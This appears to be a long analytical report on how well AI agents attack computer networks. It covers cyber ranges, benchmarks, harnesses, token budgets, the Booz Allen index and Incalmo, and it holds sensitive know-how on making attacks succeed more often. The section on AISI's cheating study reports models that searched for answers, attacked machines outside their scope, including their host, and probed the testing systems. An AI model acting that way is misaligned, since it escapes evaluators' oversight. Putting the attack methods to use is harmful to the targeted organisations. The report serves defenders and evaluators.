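| AISI switched off the models' safeguards | Too high for an ordinary customer, about right for someone with an unrestricted copy |
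| Endpoint protection ran, but no person or AI responded to alerts | Too high |
| A router error let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines | Too high |
| The designers turned off a family of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details | Too high for networks that use them |
| The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards | Too high for a fully updated network |
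| The only goal was administrative control of the research systems | Too high for an attacker who must also get data out unnoticed |
| The network was small, with no cloud identity services, real users or old equipment | Too high or too low, depending on the target |
| The agents had no human help, and a better harness or bigger budget might have improved them | Too low |

Most of these make the attack look easier than it would be. The lack of security staff probably matters most, because a median run of 15.4 hours would give a competent team plenty of time to notice an intruder and cut off its access. The router error also matters, because the models' 23 successes don't show that they could have taken over the outward-facing machines first.

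The effect of the network's size and tidiness is harder to judge. Fewer machines give an agent less to search, but real companies have old servers that nobody has updated in years and employees who fall for fraudulent emails. Many real networks would be easier to attack than Zero Energy. Others run mostly on cloud services, which the range didn't test.

The lenient conditions applied to all three models, so leniency can't explain why two always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The improvement between models is therefore better established than the success rate against a real company. If the medical device manufacturer had used GPT-5.6 Sol for its weekend test and the model had failed, the result would have offered little reassurance, because GPT-5.6 Sol also failed repeatedly against the Zero Energy network, which its successors took over every time.

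Even GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only what it couldn't do with the harness and budget that AISI gave it. A new harness can quickly change how models rank. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index, a test of 18 models on a live network, until a cheap harness let other models finish too.

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by urging organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. That advice seems right even if the success rate against a staffed network is far below 78%. An attacker can afford many failed runs at $168 each, and a company can no longer assume that good configuration will stop an AI agent if nobody is watching the network. AISI also said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability.

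### Real software and hardware

Zero Energy is still a test network. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that uses products people run, such as phones, databases, browsers and routers. Each challenge specifies the system, the goal (such as reading a protected file), and the access, tools, information and budget the agent starts with, but the agent chooses how to reach the goal. It proves success by recovering a hidden string that it can obtain only by achieving the goal.

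Nobody knows the solutions in advance, so Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge will be. It considers how complex the system is, how closely other researchers have examined it, and how many flaws an attacker would probably need to combine. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite.

Working with OpenAI, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the predicted difficulty is only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for an AI agent. Irregular advises reading results across the whole set rather than from any single challenge.

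GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days in widely used products. One, in the latest release of a database system, let the model run its own code on the server. Another was in a browser, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox (the barrier that confines malicious code), so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to do serious damage. A third let a phone app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them.

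Irregular also tested the skills involved in an attack separately. Average success rose from 27% to 59% on long scenarios that require planning and recovery from mistakes, but only from 51% to 52% on short tasks in evading detection. The small gain in evasion is an important caveat to Zero Energy, where avoiding detection mattered less than it would against a staffed network.

Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. One likely reason is that a company network contains many products and settings, and an attacker needs only one route through them. A single product that specialists have examined for years may have no weakness that the model can find. Zero Energy's missing protections and router error may also explain some of the difference.

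### Professionals and AI agents on a live network

Some researchers have tested AI agents on networks that were in use. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Most of the researchers work at Stanford, whose IT staff supported the study. Each participant received an ordinary student account and a machine with the usual testing tools. The professionals worked for up to ten hours and earned $2,000 each.

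The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to specialised sub-agents and a separate module checks their findings. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and another used a mix of models to supervise and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

Each finding earned points for how hard the flaw was to detect and exploit, plus points for severity, from 1 for an informative flaw to 8 for a critical one. A participant who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a few points instead of earning the credit for exploitation. The table shows how the agents ranked among the 15 participants that submitted anything.

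| Rank | Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-ranked professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

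Three more agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled during reconnaissance.

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals and cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The version that cost $18 an hour came seventh. Both ARTEMIS prices are for 2025 models.

The ranking is better evidence of skill than of who could have harmed the university, because the researchers deliberately rewarded difficult findings, while a criminal would take the easiest route. All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them high-level control of a system. Even someone only as competent as the lowest-ranked professional could therefore have started a serious attack with a student account and ten hours.

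Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings, but nearly half of what the cheaper version of ARTEMIS submitted was wrong. In one case, the agent reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had only sent it back to the login page. Defenders spend hours checking errors like this. The errors are much less of a problem for an attacker, because a false finding fails when the attacker tries to use it, though repeated failures may set off alarms.

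The test was easier than a real attack in one important respect, because the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. But ten hours is short compared with the one to two weeks of an ordinary penetration test, and current models are far stronger than those of 2025. The agents' scores probably underestimate what an attacker could do to that network today, unless the university's defences are very good at stopping intruders.

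### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for weaknesses in a research platform that the institute itself depends on. The teams worked on a separate copy with the same detection systems but no real data. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted other people's data or login details.

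They tried three methods. The first was to have a commercial coding agent review the platform's source code. This took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but an experienced engineer found that many of the reported flaws were minor or impossible to exploit. Sorting through the reports took so long that this method used the most staff time of the three.

The other methods were to let an agent explore the platform unaided and to have a security researcher direct a model step by step. Both methods revealed a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. The attack had five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150, and the tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

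A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the unaided agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions. A company with only the basic system could have lost data without a warning. Testing without a response team overstates what an attacker could do only if the real team would have noticed something.

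The agent started with a researcher's access, so the search didn't test whether an outsider could get in. For the manufacturer, the closest comparison is an attacker who has stolen an employee's account.

### Planted weaknesses, remembered answers and cheating

Success rates on a range can also mislead because the designers made sure a route exists. An agent's chance of breaking into a real network is the chance that a usable route exists multiplied by the chance that the agent finds it. Mythos Preview eventually finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. If only half of comparable company networks contained a route of similar difficulty, the same model would get into about 30% of them. But a large, neglected network may contain more routes than the range does, in which case the success rate on the range would understate what an attacker could do. Zero Energy and FrontierCyber avoid this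 problem by leaving the agent to find whatever weaknesses are there.

A model may also have seen the answer during training. Irregular points out that many cyber benchmarks rely on flaws whose causes, fixes or solutions are already public, so a good score can reflect memory as well as skill. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that its agents sometimes retrieved published solutions while working. Remembered and retrieved answers both inflate estimates of how well a model finds new flaws. This matters less for a company that hasn't installed last year's updates, since an attacker can break in using known flaws.

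All five models examined in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, tried to cheat on capture-the-flag tasks. AISI defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or leaving its permitted scope to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. CyberScoop names the models as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used an AI monitor to read records of the attempts, and it treats its rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases.

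Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked computers outside the exercise, including the one they were running on, or probed the testing software for the answer. In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and this set off a security alert. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

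Cheating inflates a score only when it succeeds and nobody notices. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks but cheated on 14 of them, its score should be 26. AISI reviews the records behind its published results by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating in them has gone undetected. A company that buys an automated penetration test should ask whether anyone reviews the test's records by hand.

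For the manufacturer, though, an agent that cheats may be a warning, because real attackers don't have to stay within a permitted scope. A model that breaks into the testing system has shown that it can break into that system, even if the exercise was meant to measure something else. If the manufacturer's agent reached the customer database through a supplier that was off limits, it broke the rules of the test but found a route that a criminal could use.

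A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently than it would in a real attack, which could make its score too high or too low.

### What happens when someone defends the network

Most ranges have no active defenders, which is their most obvious difference from a real company. AISI acknowledges this of its own earlier ranges. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for evaluations to include active defenders, partly because models may soon solve nearly all of the ranges without them.

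A few researchers have tested AI attack agents against AI defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, led by researchers at Alias Robotics, which develops such agents, compared attacks on the same networks with and without an AI defender. The attacker captured between 41% and 100% of the available targets, depending on the network, when there was no defender, and between 0% and 55% when there was one.

Defenses worked much better on some networks than on others. On two networks from an open-source platform, with 6 and 30 machines, the best defensive arrangement cut the attacker's success rate from 100% to zero. On a military-style network, the attacker took all 16 machines when unopposed and none with a defender present. On a simulated company network, the defender only slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of machines it took by 45%.

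That last result depended on which model was defending. A smaller model, which Alias Robotics designed to run on a customer's own computers, detected the attacker ten times faster than the frontier model did. But it failed to change passwords and locked itself out of machines, and the attacker still took 11 of 13, as many as with no defender.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 more contests, also run at Alias Robotics. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five known state-linked hacking groups. An AI defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attack began, and each contest lasted about six hours in total. The attacker won all ten contests on a company network, taking between 2 and 12 machines. The defender won or forced a stalemate in all ten contests on a military network. This pattern held across all the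 hacking groups and defending models.

In eight of the ten contests on the company network, the attacker took over the defender's tool for managing its machines and used it to control them. Adding defences usually makes an attack harder, but powerful security tools can also give an intruder a new way to control the network. Test networks without defensive software can't reveal this kind of weakness.

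The ten military results don't prove that a good AI defender can stop an AI attacker. Balassone and colleagues note that in the earlier study, an unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours to take over a military-grade network, compared with four hours for a company network. If their own military network was similarly difficult, five and a half hours may not have been enough even without a defender. They argue that more time wouldn't have helped, because the attackers had run out of promising routes and kept repeating the same scans. That may be true of Claude Opus 4.6, which completed an average of half the steps in The Last Ones. A newer model might have kept finding things to try, as GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy for a median of more than 42 hours.

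## How much do better tools, more computing power and tuning add?

The manufacturer's weekend test used one model with one harness and one budget. An attacker could start with the same model, spend weeks improving the harness and use a larger budget, and could also retrain the model if it is open-weight. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that hacking suits this kind of improvement unusually well because an attacker can easily tell when an attempt has worked, for example by checking whether the agent has read a protected file. A program can therefore run thousands of attempts and keep whatever succeeds, without an expert judging each one. Criminals can also afford the attempts, since ransomware alone earns them an estimated billion dollars or more a year.

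### Five ways to improve an agent

Wei and colleagues asked how much an attacker could improve an agent with a little computing power and no outside help, such as expert advice or a stronger model. They tried five methods:

1. More attempts: the attacker runs the agent from the start again and again until one run succeeds.
2. Longer attempts: the agent gets more rounds of issuing a command and reading the result.
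3. Prompt refinement: after a failed attempt, the model reads the record of it and rewrites its own instructions for the next one.
4. Self-training: the attacker collects the agent's successful attempts on practice tasks and trains the model further on them.
5. Workflow refinement: the model proposes changes to the harness's working procedure, and the attacker keeps the version that does best on practice tasks.

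The first three methods use computing power during the attack, and the last two use it beforehand.

To measure the effect of more attempts, Wei and colleagues use pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. They run the agent *n* times on each task, count the successes *c*, and calculate:

pass@*k* = average over all tasks of [1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)]

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only failures. Suppose the agent succeeds in 3 of 12 runs on a task. Its pass@1 is 3/12, or 25%. Of the 792 possible sets of five runs, 126 contain only failures, so its pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or 84%.

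A task that the agent never solves contributes zero, however large *k* is. If a test consists of the task above and another that the agent fails in all 12 runs, pass@5 is 42%, and no number of attempts can raise the score above 50%.

Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model from 2024, in an existing harness. Their main test drew on 100 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students. They discarded ten tasks that nobody could solve, used 54 for practice and held back the other 36 for the final test.

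More attempts and longer attempts both raised the score considerably, but with diminishing returns. In long attempts, the agent often got stuck repeating the same command, and extra rounds didn't help. Prompt refinement worked better than retrying, although it added only one step per attempt. The agent could partly identify why it had failed, and it searched more efficiently the next time.

Five passes of self-training on records of only 33 solved practice tasks improved the agent's score on the held-back tasks. After ten passes, the model did better on the practice tasks when it had a single attempt but worse when it had many, because its attempts had become too similar. Workflow refinement also produced better procedures, but the results varied a lot from one version to the next.

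Wei and colleagues then gave the attacker a fixed budget of eight hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip, at a total cost of less than $36. The original agent solved 58% of the 36 held-back tasks on a single attempt, or about 21. The best use of the budget raised this to at least 81%, or 29 tasks, a relative increase of more than 40%.

Part of this gain comes from comparing one attempt with several, and a tester could match that part by running the same agent more times. The rest is harder to match. The manufacturer assumed a fixed success rate when it calculated bounds from its 12 failed runs, but an agent that rewrites its own instructions may become more likely to succeed with each attempt.

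The tasks were easy and the model is now old, so the 40% doesn't carry over to a current model attacking a company. A model that already solves 95% of such tasks can barely improve on them. Harder tasks leave more room for improvement, and real attackers would have many more options than Wei and colleagues allowed, including web search, better training methods and people who read the logs and fix what went wrong.

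Wei and colleagues reviewed seven earlier published evaluations. Five allowed repeated attempts and two varied the length of an attempt, but none tried the other three methods. They recommend that testers at least keep increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

### Targets that an attacker can retry

Most of the gain in this experiment depended on the attacker being able to start again. Wei and colleagues distinguish *non-stateful* targets, which an attacker can reset to the same starting point, from *stateful* ones, which keep a record of what has happened. A program file on the attacker's own computer is non-stateful, because the attacker can analyse it a thousand times without earlier attempts affecting later ones. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords is stateful, as is a website that blocks an address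 after one suspicious request.

Against a stateful target, Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker has one attempt, so *k* is 1. This rules out repeated sampling and prompt refinement, and longer attempts help less because the agent can't undo a bad step. The attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, by self-training or workflow refinement. Both need practice tasks and a lot of computing power, and when computing power was limited, they added less than the methods that rely on retrying.

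This limits an attacker on a live company network, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm or lead staff to change a password. But many companies ignore minor alerts, so few intruders get exactly one attempt. An attacker can also make part of a stateful target non-stateful by building a copy. If the manufacturer's remote-access system is a commercial product, a hostile group can buy the same product, practise on it for months, and approach the real one only when the attack works reliably. The group can't so easily copy what is particular to the manufacturer, such as its accounts, permissions and staff habits.

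Wei and colleagues also count a target as non-stateful if the attacker can find many identical ones. A ransomware group that doesn't care which company it robs can treat 500 companies with the same remote-access system as 500 attempts, and each company sees only one of them. A state that specifically wants the manufacturer's designs can't substitute another company.

### Larger token budgets

Until recently, letting an agent run for longer did little to raise its score, because older models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. Evaluators could therefore set modest limits on run length without missing much of what a model could do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how this changed with the models released around November 2025.

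AISI ran part of its private set of cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular ran part of its own set with a limit of 1,000 turns. The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allow, and they solved some tasks that no model had solved before. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the model's ability.

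AISI found that the success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

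With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the same prices, a run 25 times as long would cost about $250 on average and at most $1,500. A group that wants to get into one particular company can easily afford that, but an evaluator who wants to run 100 tasks ten times each at that length would pay about $250,000. Attackers can therefore afford to spend more per attempt than evaluators, because they need to solve only one task.

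The logarithmic pattern can't continue forever, since success rates can't exceed 100%, and some tasks may be impossible for a model at any budget. AISI also cautions that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to determine exact success rates. It couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's, though newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of harness. Results from METR, an independent evaluator, suggest that some software engineering tasks don't show the same continued gains.

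Still, the finding affects every estimate that relies on a capped run, including AISI's own estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete. A cap that was generous for a 2024 model can be the main reason a 2026 model fails. If the manufacturer's agent was still finding new things to try when the weekend ended, the time limit partly explains its failure.

### Cost per success

A bigger budget raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but an attacker who can retry may do better with several cheap attempts than with one expensive one. Irregular proposes comparing these approaches by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number that succeed.

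Suppose an attacker runs an agent 100 times at each of three spending limits, and every run spends up to its limit.

| Limit per run | Successes in 100 runs | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| $5 | 20 | $500 | $25 |
| $20 | 30 | $2,000 | $67 |

The cost per success is lowest with a $5 budget. At $1, the agent almost never has time to finish, and at $20, most of the extra money goes to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or reached a dead end. AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success on their difficult tasks fell and then rose as the budget grew.

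The best spending limit per run depends on whether the attacker can retry. An attacker with $20 can retry against a program on their own computer, so they should split the money into four $5 runs. Each run has a 20% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success is 59% (1 − 0.8^4) if the runs are independent, compared with 30% for a single $20 run. Against a network that will shut the attacker out after the first failure, the $20 run is better because a $5 run has only a 20% chance of success. A tester who wants to know what an attacker could do to a stateful target should therefore look at the success rate of long runs, even if those runs produce fewer successes per dollar.

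In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured these costs on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges. The open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the challenges with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. The average cost of a solved challenge rose from $1.03 to $1.45, but raising the limit added about $18 in spending for four more solved challenges, or roughly $4.60 each. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% at an average of $1.16 and gained little from the larger limit, because it had already finished most of the challenges it could solve.

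These sums are small even for a petty criminal, so cost is unlikely to stop an attacker from using the larger limit. Cybench is public, though, so the models may have remembered some solutions, and challenges of this kind are much easier than breaking into a company network.

The same experiment included a defensive task, in which agents investigated records of past attacks. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Success depended more on choosing the right searches than on how much the model could reason. If that holds more widely, a defender can't expect to keep up with an attacker just by matching their spending.

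### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

The US consulting firm Booz Allen designed its Cyber Weapon Index to measure what models can do without help from a harness. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (September 2026) ranks 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese. Each model controlled an attacking machine and issued one command at a time, with no menu of tools.

The index averages two scores. The first measures how well a model finds flaws in finished software without access to the source code. One test uses a small program with a planted flaw, and a harder one uses a large software library with a real, previously unpublished flaw. The second score measures how far the model gets through a seven-stage attack on a live Windows network, from reconnaissance to administrative control of the whole network. Booz Allen scored this part from network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors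 as well as the model's own record, so false claims of success in that record couldn't raise the score.

The table shows some of the original results.

| Rank | Model | Finding flaws | Network attack | Index | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | Full control |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | Lateral movement |
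| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Full control |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 | Full control |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | Initial access |
| 18 | Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 9 | 4 | None |

Booz Allen ran the network attack with models starting either with a stolen employee credential or outside the network with nothing. Claude Mythos took full control in every attempt with the credential, and it was the only model to succeed from outside. Four models took full control at some point, so the credential raised the number that could take over this network from one to four.

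Getting in was easier for the models than taking over. About two-thirds of them reliably gained initial access without a credential, but most then stalled. For the manufacturer, this suggests that an attacker with a mid-ranking model is already a problem if an employee's password leaks, and that keeping such an attacker out of the network may be harder than containing them inside it.

When Booz Allen paired Claude Sonnet, one of the stalled models, with an attack harness, it "rivaled Claude Mythos' performance". The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 5, which ranked 15th with 13 points, and reports that the harness closed a gap of 67 points. Booz Allen concluded that organisations should assess the model, harness and tools together, because simple supporting software was enough to get weaker models past the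 point where they stalled.

Booz Allen published very little about this result. It didn't describe the harness, give Sonnet's score with it, or report the number of runs, so it's unclear whether Sonnet matched Mythos once or every time. It also didn't specify which half of the index Sonnet improved on. Sonnet scored zero for finding flaws, and a harness that organises an attack seems more likely to help with the network half, where the gap was 59 points. A fair comparison would also give Mythos the harness, since an attacker with access to Mythos would use one too.

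The flaw-finding score also has problems. Booz Allen writes that models of every kind scored close to the maximum on the planted flaw, yet eight of the 18 models have a total flaw-finding score of zero. It also writes that nine frontier models all scored zero on the real flaw, but then says that Anthropic's frontier models identified it. The Next Web suggests that the zero refers to the scoring rather than to every attempt. The network results are more trustworthy than this half of the index because they are based on logs.

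Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, objects that Booz Allen left out the cost of the attacks, and argues that even a five-figure cost might deter criminals. AISI's Zero Energy runs typically cost a few hundred dollars, so Booz Allen's attacks probably cost far less than that. Sanabria also assumes that nobody was trying to stop the attacks, although Booz Allen calls the network "defended".

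Booz Allen has a commercial interest in its finding that cheap software can make ordinary models dangerous. In the press release that announced the index, Booz Allen (2026) also launched Vellox Labs Guile, a product for disrupting AI attackers, and reported that its countermeasures had cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. Other studies support the finding, but the commercial interest is a reason to want the missing numbers.

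Within a week, Booz Allen reissued the report with an addendum that superseded the original rankings where noted. As Sanabria reads the new charts, Mythos and GPT-6 Astra now took full control reliably, and three other models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, did so occasionally. By 28 October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models. Claude Opus 5 ranked first, taking full control in every attempt with and without the credential, and Booz Allen counted three models at this level. The best network-attack score for a Chinese model had risen from 47 to 70 with GLM-5.3-Flash, which runs on a user's own computers. None of these models had a harness.

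### Incalmo, an earlier and better documented case

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic had demonstrated the same effect more than a year earlier. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) first investigated why language models failed to attack networks of dozens of machines. In existing harnesses, the models wasted effort on irrelevant tasks, made mistakes in detailed commands, and lost track of the machines they had already taken over. With the best of these harnesses, they completed only 1% to 30% of the tasks an attack required, depending on the model.

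Singer and colleagues therefore built Incalmo, a toolkit in which the model only plans, choosing broad tasks such as scanning part of the network or looking for sensitive data. Specialised programs then carry out each task with reliable methods. Other programs keep track of what the attacker has learned and which machines it controls, so the model doesn't have to remember this.

In early results published with Carnegie Mellon in June 2025, Anthropic reported that models using Incalmo fully compromised five of ten simulated networks and partly compromised four more. Without it, the only success was a single file that Claude Sonnet 3.5 took from one network. In a later version of the study, Singer and colleagues used 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines to compare Incalmo with the best existing harness, which relied on instructions written with an expert's help. Both harnesses used Claude Sonnet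 4. The model reached at least one important machine or set of data on 37 of the 40 networks with Incalmo, and on three with the other harness. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

Both arms used the same model, so the model can't explain the difference. Booz Allen didn't publish such a comparison. Singer and colleagues also found that the toolkit mattered more than model size. With Incalmo, even the small Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded on most of the networks.

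Some of Incalmo's advantage came from the researchers who built it. Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had designed some of the tools with these test networks in mind and would need to add more tools to threaten real networks. The attacks also used only known flaws, and nobody was defending the networks. A group attacking the manufacturer with Incalmo would therefore do worse than 37 out of 40. But expertise has to be written into a harness only once. Singer and colleagues released Incalmo publicly, mainly for defenders, and anyone can now build on it.

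### Do stronger models need less help?

A model that is good enough at programming can write its own tools and keep its own notes. On this view, harnesses like Incalmo make up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have, so defenders should worry less each year about an attacker's private harness.

Anthropic's later tests offer some support for this. Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes the company's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could attack a minority of Anthropic's test networks without the custom toolkit that earlier models had needed. In a simulation of the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, the model stole all the personal data using only standard tools. It immediately recognised a publicly known flaw and wrote code to exploit it.

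Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only two of five trials on that network, and that it made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks tested. In less than a year, the toolkit had gone from being essential on almost every network to being essential on just over half. By December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were building and repairing their own tools on Zero Energy.

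Researchers have more data on coding agents, which use similar harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compares harnesses on software-engineering tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success ranged from 33.6% in the worst harness to 53.6% in the best. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, it ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Some of this narrowing is inevitable, because a model near the top of the scale has fewer failures left to fix. But the best harness had 30% fewer failures than the worst with the older model, and only 16% fewer with the newer ones. The comparison is rough, since it covers fewer harnesses for the newer models and mixes two versions of Opus.

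A cleaner experiment found that the harness had almost no effect on success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three recent open-weight models on 642 coding tasks in three harnesses. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7%, and the harness 0.3%. The harness did affect cost. Kimi K3, for example, used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 1.3 million in another. Halving the cost per success would let an attacker make twice as many attempts with the same money, so a better harness would still help an attacker who can retry.

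But other results from 2026 suggest that the harness can still make a large difference. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment by Starace that ran five models in three harnesses on tasks for general-purpose assistants. The same model's score varied by up to 28 percentage points between harnesses. Another study it cites tested 66 combinations and found that changing the harness could reverse the ranking of frontier models. The model in Booz Allen's test, Sonnet 5, was also recent.

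Two differences probably explain much of the disagreement, and the first is the baseline each study used for comparison. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that most cybersecurity experiments with Mythos already used a harness, because coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. The coding studies compare one competent general-purpose harness with another and find small differences. Singer and colleagues found a huge difference, but they compared a specialised attack toolkit with much cruder software, and Booz Allen started from almost nothing. An attacker who switches from one popular coding agent to another will probably gain less than Sonnet gained from its harness.

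The other difference is how hard the task is for the model. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a simple harness for AI penetration tests, cites evidence that minimal harnesses are enough for frontier models, while more elaborate ones help smaller models on networks of several machines. A harness helps most when the model can nearly do the task alone. Newer models can do more tasks unaided, but they also make new targets worth attacking, and a harness may again help with those. Nobody has yet published a test like Singer and colleagues', with and without a specialised toolkit, that uses the strongest models of late 2026 on a network as hard as Zero Energy.

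A hostile group can also use several harnesses at once. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) reports a test that ran the same model in different harnesses on 33 capture-the-flag challenges. The best single harness solved 15, four harnesses together solved 17, and harnesses that shared their findings as they worked solved 19. With so few challenges, these differences could be due to chance, and using four harnesses also gives the model four attempts. But if different harnesses lead the same model to different solutions, a tester who uses only one will miss some of what the model can find.

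How much the manufacturer should worry about an attacker's harness therefore depends on which model it tested. If it tested a frontier model in a good coding agent with a large budget, a better harness would probably lower an attacker's costs and open a few extra routes. If it tested a smaller model to save money, a hostile group with a specialised toolkit might regularly succeed where the manufacturer's agent always failed, as Sonnet 4 did on 34 more networks once it had Incalmo.

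## How much does extra information add?

A tester can improve the harness or increase the budget, but can't supply information that only the attacker has. An attacker might have an employee's stolen password, stolen source code, a zero-day, an insider's account of the network, notes from an earlier break-in, or private data for training a model. Any of these can help the attacker skip a stage of the attack, narrow the search for a weakness, or rehearse on a copy of the target system.

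### What an attacker may know

Suppose an outsider has a 20% chance of getting into the medical device manufacturer's network, then a 50% chance of reaching the database server, and then a 50% chance of getting the data out. The whole attack has a 5% chance of success. A working password raises the chance of getting into the network to nearly 100%, which raises the overall chance to nearly 25%. In 2021, a ransomware group got into the network of the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, which had leaked. The company shut its pipeline for several days. In Booz Allen's network test, a stolen credential also helped, raising the number of models that took full control from one to four.

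An insider can supply access and also explain which machines matter. In 2000, Vitek Boden, who had worked for the contractor that installed the sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used his knowledge of the system to release about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. This kind of knowledge would save an AI agent a lot of searching. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) built eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, 113 of which were not on any planned attack route. The agents it tested wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness.

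Stolen source code narrows an attacker's search for flaws and makes it easier to rehearse an attack. In October 2025, F5, whose devices manage traffic for many large networks, announced that a state-backed intruder had taken part of the source code for its main product. The intruder also took configuration details for a small share of customers and information about flaws that F5 hadn't yet fixed. F5 said it knew of no critical flaws among those. None of its customers could have given their testers the same files.

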